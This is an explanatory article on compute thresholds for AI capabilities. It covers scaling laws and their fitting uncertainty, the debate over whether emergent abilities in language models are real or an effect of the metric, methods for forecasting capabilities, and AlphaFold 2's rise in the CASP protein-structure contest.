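# Compute thresholds for scientific capabilities, and why the required scale is so uncertain

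## Compute, capability and the idea of a threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of computation at which an AI system first shows a stated capability, with its methods and data held fixed. People who study AI in science use the idea to explain why a tool can have little effect on a field for years and then, within a generation or two of models, change what its researchers can do. Forecasters estimate how much computation a future capability would need, then work out when somebody could afford that much. The threshold is hard to estimate in both uses, and for the most ambitious capabilities, published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

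### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, not a rate per second like the figures that chip makers quote (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The largest known training run in the key findings of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A single chip doing $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 16,000 years to complete it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

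Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the compute a trained model uses to work on a task. A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that extra inference compute improves only the answer to the current question. However, a user can reserve it for hard questions.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce its loss. Loss is a measure of prediction error, and lower is better. For a language model, the thing to predict is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Loss falls with compute in a very regular way, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) documented early on. Researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law and now usually write it as a power law with a floor:

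$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute. No amount of compute removes the floor $L_\infty$, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Researchers estimate the constants $A$ and $\alpha$ from a series of smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss, which is the part above the floor, by $10^{-\alpha}$ (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*).

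A well-known set of constants goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 trained language models. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they refitted the curve to 240 of the runs. Their exponents are 0.348 for the number of parameters and 0.366 for the number of training tokens. If a developer splits compute optimally between a bigger model and more text, these combine into a single exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.18, which is their product divided by their sum. The loss floor is 1.82. Using the common approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token, the predicted loss is 2.14 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, 2.03 at $10^{23}$ and 1.96 at $10^{24}$. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes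 49 times the compute.

Anyone who wants to know how much compute a given loss requires has to run the curve backwards:

$$C = \left(\frac{A}{L - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Because the exponent is small, the compute estimate is very sensitive to the target loss. With $\alpha$ at 0.18, the power $1/\alpha$ is about 5.6, so a target excess loss that is 10 percent lower requires about 80 percent more compute. Errors in the constants have a larger effect. Halving the excess loss would take about 49 times the compute under this fit but about 88 times under the original 2022 constants, even though the two fits describe largely the same training runs.

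Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on four published series of training runs. For each series, they looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure, then extended those curves to 300 times the largest run. The curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better fitting software can remove some of this spread, but not all of it. On synthetic data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Capabilities are harder to predict than loss, which is the most predictable quantity in the field.

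### Three things called a threshold

A structural biologist wants a predicted protein structure accurate enough to plan an experiment around, and a mathematician wants a proof without a gap. Low loss is useful to them only insofar as it leads to such results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they predict technical metrics rather than value to users. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though the model had improved roughly as the scaling laws implied.

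The idea of a threshold is meant to connect compute with usefulness. Below some amount of compute, a tool is useless to a science because researchers would have to redo its work. Above that amount, they can do things they could not do before. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give a strong version of the idea, in which AI systems appear to gain qualitatively new abilities on reaching a threshold in training or at inference, much as water freezes at a certain temperature. But people use "threshold" for at least three different events, only one of which resembles freezing.

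One kind of threshold is a sharp bend in the performance curve, where scores stay near chance while compute grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold, then climb steeply. Smooth improvement on individual steps can produce such a bend. If an argument has twenty steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the whole argument about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Researchers dispute how many of the sudden abilities reported in language models are just an effect of this all-or-nothing scoring, but the jump is real either way for a user who needs the whole argument.

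A model that improves smoothly can also reach a threshold of usefulness, set by something external such as the accuracy of the best laboratory method or the error an engineer can tolerate. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, became important to biologists when its errors approached those of experiments. This kind of threshold is the easiest to forecast if the trend in the error is known and people have agreed beforehand on where the threshold is, but often there is no such agreement.

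A capability may be within reach for years before any laboratory has the money and the motive to try for it, in which case the apparent threshold only marks when someone decided to fund the attempt. Past attempts also give only a range for the compute required, between the largest that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If a developer goes straight from a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP to one of $10^{24}$, the two orders of magnitude between them remain untested, and even gradual improvement across that range will look like a sudden jump.

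These distinctions determine what a forecaster should watch. Extrapolating loss gives little warning of a bend, at least until someone finds a finer measure of progress on the same task. To predict a crossing, a forecaster should follow the error trend, and to predict a first attempt, the size of budgets. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for modest optimism about bends, because they seem most common on narrow tasks, while averages over many tasks have risen smoothly with scale. That helps someone forecasting the whole economy more than someone interested in one problem in one science.

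Lawmakers use "compute threshold" in a different sense, to mean the amount of training compute above which a rule covers a model. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework set it at $10^{26}$. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A model's abilities need not change when its training compute passes such a threshold.

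### Why a threshold has no fixed value

The definition at the start holds methods and data fixed, but in practice they always change. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given performance, lowers every threshold from year to year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A threshold in FLOP measured with GPT-3's methods would have been too high for the later model.

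To put models of different years on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round down. (Some economists give the term another meaning: for Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, effective compute is the amount of AI research labour that a stock of chips can supply.)

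The factor for algorithms is the least certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, and its author, who produced some of the underlying estimates, calls the evidence shoddy. At 3× a year, a requirement of $10^{25}$ FLOP falls to about $4 \times 10^{22}$ after five years; at 10× a year, it falls to $10^{20}$, about 400 times lower.

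Even a well-measured rate would not remove the uncertainty, because some methods give most of their benefit only at large scale. The same essay describes experiments in which the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach the same loss at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a more extreme hypothetical example, a method that saves 2× at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 1000× at $10^{25}$. In such a case, no single factor converts old compute figures to new ones, and a laboratory that tests an idea only on small models can miss most of its value.

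The compute needed for a capability also depends on the training data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so the lower figure is a threshold for developers who can learn from an existing model, and it understates the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time.

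Finally, inference compute can substitute for training compute. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model with a 1 percent success rate therefore has a 63 percent chance over 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance over 300. This substitution works only if someone can recognise the right answer. A weak model with a large amount of inference compute may match a stronger one when answers are quick to check, as with a formal proof, but it will not when each check takes weeks in a laboratory. Zhao and Ren note more generally that a poor method of selecting answers caps the benefit, however many candidates the model produces.

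A usable statement of a threshold therefore includes its conditions, for example about $10^{24}$ FLOP with 2022 architectures, a particular dataset and one attempt per problem. A FLOP count alone omits most of what a forecaster needs.

### Transformative AI and the question of its cost

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* concentrates on one route to it, through systems that automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. On that account, transformative AI is the extreme case of the tools that individual sciences already have.

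Forecasters ask about compute mainly because they can measure it. Genewein and colleagues split the forecasting problem into how much compute will exist and how it will turn into capability. They regard the first part as far more tractable, since growth has been steady for a decade or longer. If the compute required for a capability were known, forecasters could compare it with the trend to get a date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* works this way. It uses investment and hardware prices to calculate the physical FLOP available each year, adjusts for algorithmic progress, and compares the result with a distribution over the requirement to get the probability that each year's compute is sufficient.

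There are also substantive reasons to treat compute as central. Epoch AI reasons that under optimal training the need for data grows only with about the square root of compute, so compute should run short first. Algorithms have improved at roughly the pace of hardware in fields as different as chess engines and logic solvers, which suggests that faster hardware helps researchers find and use better algorithms. Epoch AI recommends believing this last step only tentatively.

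Karnofsky points out that such forecasts assume computing power is the bottleneck, and explains how this assumption could be wrong. Training also requires researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters. This is easy to arrange for recognising images but may be prohibitively hard for running a research programme. If so, reaching the required FLOP would be necessary, but we could infer little from it about when the capability will arrive.

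Estimates of the required compute cover a very wide range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, uses a central training requirement of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP and a range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$, which it takes from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. The estimates in that report are based on the computation done by brains and by evolution. The low end of the range is about six orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4's training run used, and the high end is about fourteen orders of magnitude more.

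### Questions to ask of a new capability

We can check this way of thinking against systems that have already changed a science, because their compute is at least partly documented. We need to find out four things about each system.

1. How much compute did it take? Training and inference need separate figures, and the largest earlier attempt that failed is as informative as the success.
2. How abrupt was the change? The answer depends on whether the performance curve bent, whether a steady curve crossed a line that users cared about, or whether somebody simply paid for a much larger attempt.
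3. What else was needed? CSET's *AI and Compute*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credits AlphaFold with remarkable progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record-breaking computing power, so data or design must have carried much of the load.
4. Who forecast it? A forecast counts if its author published it before the result and named a capability together with a date or an amount of compute. "Progress will continue" does not qualify.

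## Language-model abilities that appeared suddenly with scale

Researchers have studied sudden jumps in performance most closely in language models, because developers train the same design at many sizes and can give every size the same test. If a jump comes from the scoring, forecasters should be able to anticipate it by using a finer-grained score on small models, but they may see little warning if the models themselves change abruptly.

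### The 2022 catalogue

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay close to random guessing until training compute reaches some critical scale, then rise well above chance. The definition implies that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

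Most of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which a tester puts a few solved examples in front of a new question and does no further training. Several came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did so only at $10^{23}$. The catalogue lists the scale at which each ability appeared in a particular family of models:

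| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 57 topics | GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 280 billion |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 70 billion |
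| Word in Context | PaLM | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 540 billion |
| Maths word problems, with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 68 billion |
| Eight-digit addition, with a scratchpad and finetuning | LaMDA | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ | 40 million |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since Grok 4 used about 200 times as much training compute as PaLM. They were imprecise even at the time. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing and models trained with 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP did much better, so the threshold could lie anywhere in a thirty- to fifty-fold range. Chinchilla also did much better than guessing, with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, which suggests that compute predicted the ability better than parameter count did.

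The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla could not beat chance on it even at their largest sizes. Because scaling up GPT-3 had not helped, its developers suspected its design and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. That redesign proved unnecessary, because PaLM beat chance without it at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, although a smaller PaLM at $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP had scored much lower.

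The last row of the table shows how much the compute needed can depend on the method. When researchers finetuned small LaMDA models (trained them further on the task) to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at about $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. GPT-3 had needed some 3,500 times as much compute to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3 had no special training in addition, but a forecaster who took the GPT-3 figure as the compute required for long addition would have greatly overestimated it. Wei and colleagues themselves warned against treating such figures as fixed.

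"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also reported the models' loss on the correct answers for six of the BIG-Bench tasks. Loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not yet improved, a finding that the paper's critics later built on.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researcher's choice of metric produces many of these jumps. Suppose that the loss per token on some task, $\ell$, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is then $q = e^{-\ell}$, which also changes smoothly. But if the scorer gives credit only when all $r$ tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is

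$$P = q^{\,r} = e^{-r\ell}$$

The twenty-step argument in the previous section follows this formula. For a task with $r = 10$ steps, a per-step success rate $q$ of 0.5 gives an overall rate of about 0.001, 0.9 gives about 0.35, and 0.99 gives about 0.90. The slope of this curve, which Zhao and Ren give as $r q^{r-1}$, shows where progress becomes visible. Raising $q$ by one percentage point adds 0.02 points to the overall score when $q$ is 0.5, about 4 points at 0.9, and about 9 points at 0.99.

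Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving each problem will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and on the graph it then looks the same as a model that cannot do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests have a different defect, because a model gets one mark for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. If its probability for the correct option rose from 24 to 26 percent while its probability for the wrong option it had ranked first fell from 26 to 24 percent, its mark would go from zero to one.

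Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 and the instruction-trained InstructGPT, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When scored on exact answers, the models appeared to acquire the ability suddenly on problems with four- or five-digit answers. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they tested the models on many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

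In BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the abilities that an annotator had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade. For LaMDA, the jumps vanished when researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answers. The same researchers also produced a jump deliberately, using small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

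This is strong evidence that a jump on a benchmark graph need not reflect a jump in the model's abilities. But Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that they could not query several of the models in the 2022 catalogue because those models were private.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds under different metrics, test questions and prompts, and if someone can find a mechanism behind it. Changing the metric undermines the claim for some of the 2022 abilities but not for others.

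Under this formula, the loss per step must fall by a factor of 6.6 for $P$ to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, regardless of the number of steps, which cancels out. At the rate given in the previous section, reducing a language model's overall excess loss by that factor would take about 40,000 times more compute. So where exact-match scores have risen this far with only 10 to 100 times more compute, the loss on that task must have fallen much faster than the average. The metric explains why nobody saw the early part of the fall, but not why the fall was so steep. Wei and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, noting that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance.

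There are also objections to the smooth metrics. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, point out that token edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer. One can nearly always devise a score that rises smoothly, but it may not measure progress towards the ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the emergence score is 8.5, below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

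More direct evidence comes from tests that use continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, Brier score and the probability assigned to the correct option all began to improve only after pre-training loss (the loss on ordinary text) fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still saw emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they used probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks.

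Stating the threshold as a level of loss is useful because models of different sizes behave alike at the same loss. But to convert that loss into FLOP, a forecaster has to invert the scaling curve, and the result is sensitive to small errors, as described in the previous section.

### Sharp changes at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens inside language models when an ability suddenly appears. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Each of the ten runs had a different random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters.

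Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one test, the model saw a string of characters, then the same string without its last character, and had to supply the missing character. The researchers recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to the correct token, a continuous measure. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the change took less than 1 percent of training.

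Models of the same size learned the task at different times depending on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter sizes. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The jump appears to come from a change in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer selects which earlier tokens to use. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of selection. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance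 with no other change to the earlier model.

They then built artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits. Loss stayed nearly flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model found the right input bits for another output bit. With 32 input bits, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output bit depended on a single input bit or on all 32. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct bits, learning was smooth and almost immediate. Finding the pattern is evidently the slow part of learning these tasks.

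The artificial tasks matter because the loss itself dropped abruptly in them. Correct-token probability is continuous, but it is an exponential function of loss and could exaggerate a bend in the loss curve. The study is still limited evidence about the 2022 catalogue. Its jumps occur over time within a training run, whereas the earlier ones occur between models of different sizes. Different prompts for the same task also jump at different times, so a benchmark that averages thousands of questions will look smoother than any one of them. The models are small and the tasks elementary. The largest model used roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute at which GPT-3 learned three-digit addition.

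Randomness between seeds could connect the two kinds of jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks the results of many training runs fall into two clusters, successes and failures. As models grow, the share of successes increases gradually. Suppose that 3 runs in 10 succeed at one size and 9 in 10 at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 63 percent chance of seeing the smaller fail and the larger succeed. That would look like a threshold between the two sizes, even though some models of the smaller size can already do the task. An earlier workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), found that making a network deeper changes its chance of landing in the successful cluster, while making it wider improves the models that succeed.

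A very large training run is too expensive to repeat ten times, so a threshold estimated from one series of large models depends partly on luck, and nobody has measured how much.

### Why overall loss stays smooth

Total loss follows a regular curve, which is odd if models learn some things so abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this curve is the sum of many small jumps. In this account, prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, called quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

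Suppose that the $k$-th quantum on the list matters for a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, and that these fractions follow a power law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the others. Its excess loss is proportional to the sum of the remaining fractions, and that sum is itself close to a power law:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

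If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, and loss falls as a power of size with exponent $\alpha$. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, it needs ten times as much training text to learn a quantum that occurs one-tenth as often. The exponent for data is therefore smaller, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

Michaud and colleagues first built a case in which the assumptions hold. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks at once. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

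The evidence from real language is more mixed. On about ten million tokens of text, Pythia models of increasing size improved suddenly on some tokens, but on most tokens the loss fell at several different model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token draws on several quanta. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a mixture of quanta could fit almost any gradual curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. In the theory's favor, Baherwani and colleagues found that the models abruptly learned to continue a numbered list, a skill that Michaud's team had identified as a quantum in Pythia.

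The main lesson for forecasters is that each jump is small. In this model, learning one more quantum after the first $n$ removes a fraction $\alpha/n$ of the excess loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 0.083 for model size in Pythia. At that value, the next quantum after the first 10,000 would remove less than a thousandth of one percent of the excess loss. A skill that is very important to some science could therefore arrive without visibly changing the loss curve, which is a problem for anyone who uses loss as a yardstick for transformative AI. The skill's effect is easier to see in the loss on a narrow group of examples. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which splitting up the loss this way revealed breakthroughs that the average had obscured.

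Lubana and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which an ability depends on many separate facts becoming connected. They borrow it from percolation theory, which studies how networks join up as links form at random. The network starts as many small clusters. Near a critical number of links, many of them quickly merge into a single cluster that spans much of the network.

Their experiment used an invented language with a grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, in which each entity may combine only with properties from its own class. A Transformer learned the language in phases. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects may go together rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and it soon improved on two narrower tasks, including unscrambling sentences. Later, it began to combine entities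 correctly with descriptive properties it had never seen them with.

For this last change, percolation theory predicts that a network joining $E$ entities to $K$ properties forms a large cluster once it has about $\sqrt{EK}$ links. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 links out of 16 million possible ones. The model could then infer from this small share of the pairs which of the others are valid. The training needed should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so quadrupling the properties should double the training time.

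The transition in the model's grasp of valid combinations followed the square-root rule, but unscrambling followed a different one, with an exponent of 1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The theory thus predicted when the model would acquire the underlying structure, but not when it would become good at a task that uses the structure, which is usually what matters to a scientist waiting for a tool.

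### How far ahead anyone can predict

Predicting a score is fairly easy once models have begun to improve on a test. OpenAI has predicted scores for models with 1,000 times more compute than the ones it measured. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores no better than chance.

They relied on the fact that finetuning on a task brings the jump forward, so that it appears in weaker models, and that more finetuning examples bring it further forward. They finetuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA on different numbers of examples and noted the pre-training loss at which performance began to rise. They then fitted a curve to these points:

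$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + c$$

Here $D$ is the number of finetuning examples, $E(D)$ is the loss at which the ability appears, and $k$, $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The team extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict this loss for a model without finetuning. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which did acquire the abilities.

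On MMLU, the method worked with models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the method would give ten or eleven months of warning on MMLU and GSM8K, and five or six on CoLA and CommonsenseQA.

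These figures count a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. On the refitted Chinchilla curve in the previous section, loss falls by only a little more than 0.1 between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a successful prediction could still be wrong about compute by a large factor. Most of the errors with the full set of checkpoints were well below 0.1.

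Snell and colleagues also made one forecast they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The researchers predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but the largest model in the series has 70 billion.

Later work has improved on parts of this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can track a model's progress from a success rate as low as one in many thousands of attempts. This deals with the problem of small tests if the small models succeed occasionally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models reach with a given amount of compute, instead of the typical score. One reason is that training after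 the main run can bring out hidden abilities, so models with similar compute differ widely.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents a method for predicting when a model will develop induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, during an individual training run. The method uses an earlier sign inside the network to give a time range for the change. To measure false alarms, the study included runs in which the ability could never develop because the researchers had removed the necessary data or altered the design. The forecasts also passed a blind test with criteria fixed in advance. However, the result concerns a simple ability, and the method gives warning within a run that has already started, so predicting what a run ten times larger would do requires a different method.

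*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the abilities of new generations of models half a year ahead by having judges compare pairs of transcripts from tests that are no longer difficult. Its predictions were fairly accurate in general but underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which differed from the earlier models used for calibration. A forecast that assumes models will keep being built the same way will miss improvements that come from new methods, even if it predicts the effect of compute well.

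### Thresholds that remain for the user

Snell and colleagues note that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing, as it is for a mathematician who needs a complete proof. How good a model must be to be useful depends on the user's alternatives and on how easily they can check an answer.

Suppose a researcher could do the ten-step task unaided in eight hours, or check a model's attempt in one, and that attempts are free and independent. If the model has a 0.7 chance of success at each step, the researcher would expect to spend 35 hours checking before finding a correct answer, far longer than doing the task unaided. At 0.9 per step, the expected time falls to under three hours. The model starts to save time when its overall success rate passes one in eight, or about 0.81 per step.

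If a program can check each attempt in a minute, the model becomes worth using once it succeeds in 1 of 480 attempts, which requires a success rate of about 0.54 per step. If nobody can check the answers and the researcher will accept one wrong answer in a hundred, the model needs a success rate of 0.999 per step.

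## AlphaFold 2 and protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a specific three-dimensional shape. The shape determines much of what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but they need months or years of laboratory work to measure a shape. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at $100,000 or more per structure. Since the 1970s, laboratories have solved the structures of about 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1 percent of those with known sequences. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence, and biologists had set a threshold for useful predictions long before any program reached it.

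Finding a protein's structure by trying every possible shape would take far too long. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about $10^{47}$ possible shapes. Testing $10^{13}$ of them a second would take $10^{34}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Simulating the physics of folding avoids the full search, but it has required too much computation and been too inexact even for proteins of moderate size.

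### The contest and its scores

In 1994 computational biologists set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Every two years, contestants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures no laboratory has yet published, so they cannot tune their programs to the answers. They submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors superimpose the predicted chain on the measured one as well as they can. They then find the percentage $P_d$ of residues (amino acids in the chain) that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true positions, and average four cutoffs:

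$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre, somewhat less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction with 60 percent of its residues within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 95 percent within 4 Å and all within 8 Å scores about 84. CASP's assessors treat a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

For two decades the best programs fell far short of it. Hill and Stein report that the winners' averages rarely exceeded 40 through 2016, and Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, gives a range of 30 to 50 for the 2010s. DeepMind first entered in 2018, with AlphaFold, and averaged nearly 60. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2, an entirely redesigned program, and averaged nearly 90. On proteins with few known relatives, the hardest category, AlphaFold 2 scored 87. DeepMind's lead over the field also grew, from a summed score of 52.8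 against 36.6 for the next group in 2018, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, to 244.0 against 92.1 in 2020, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

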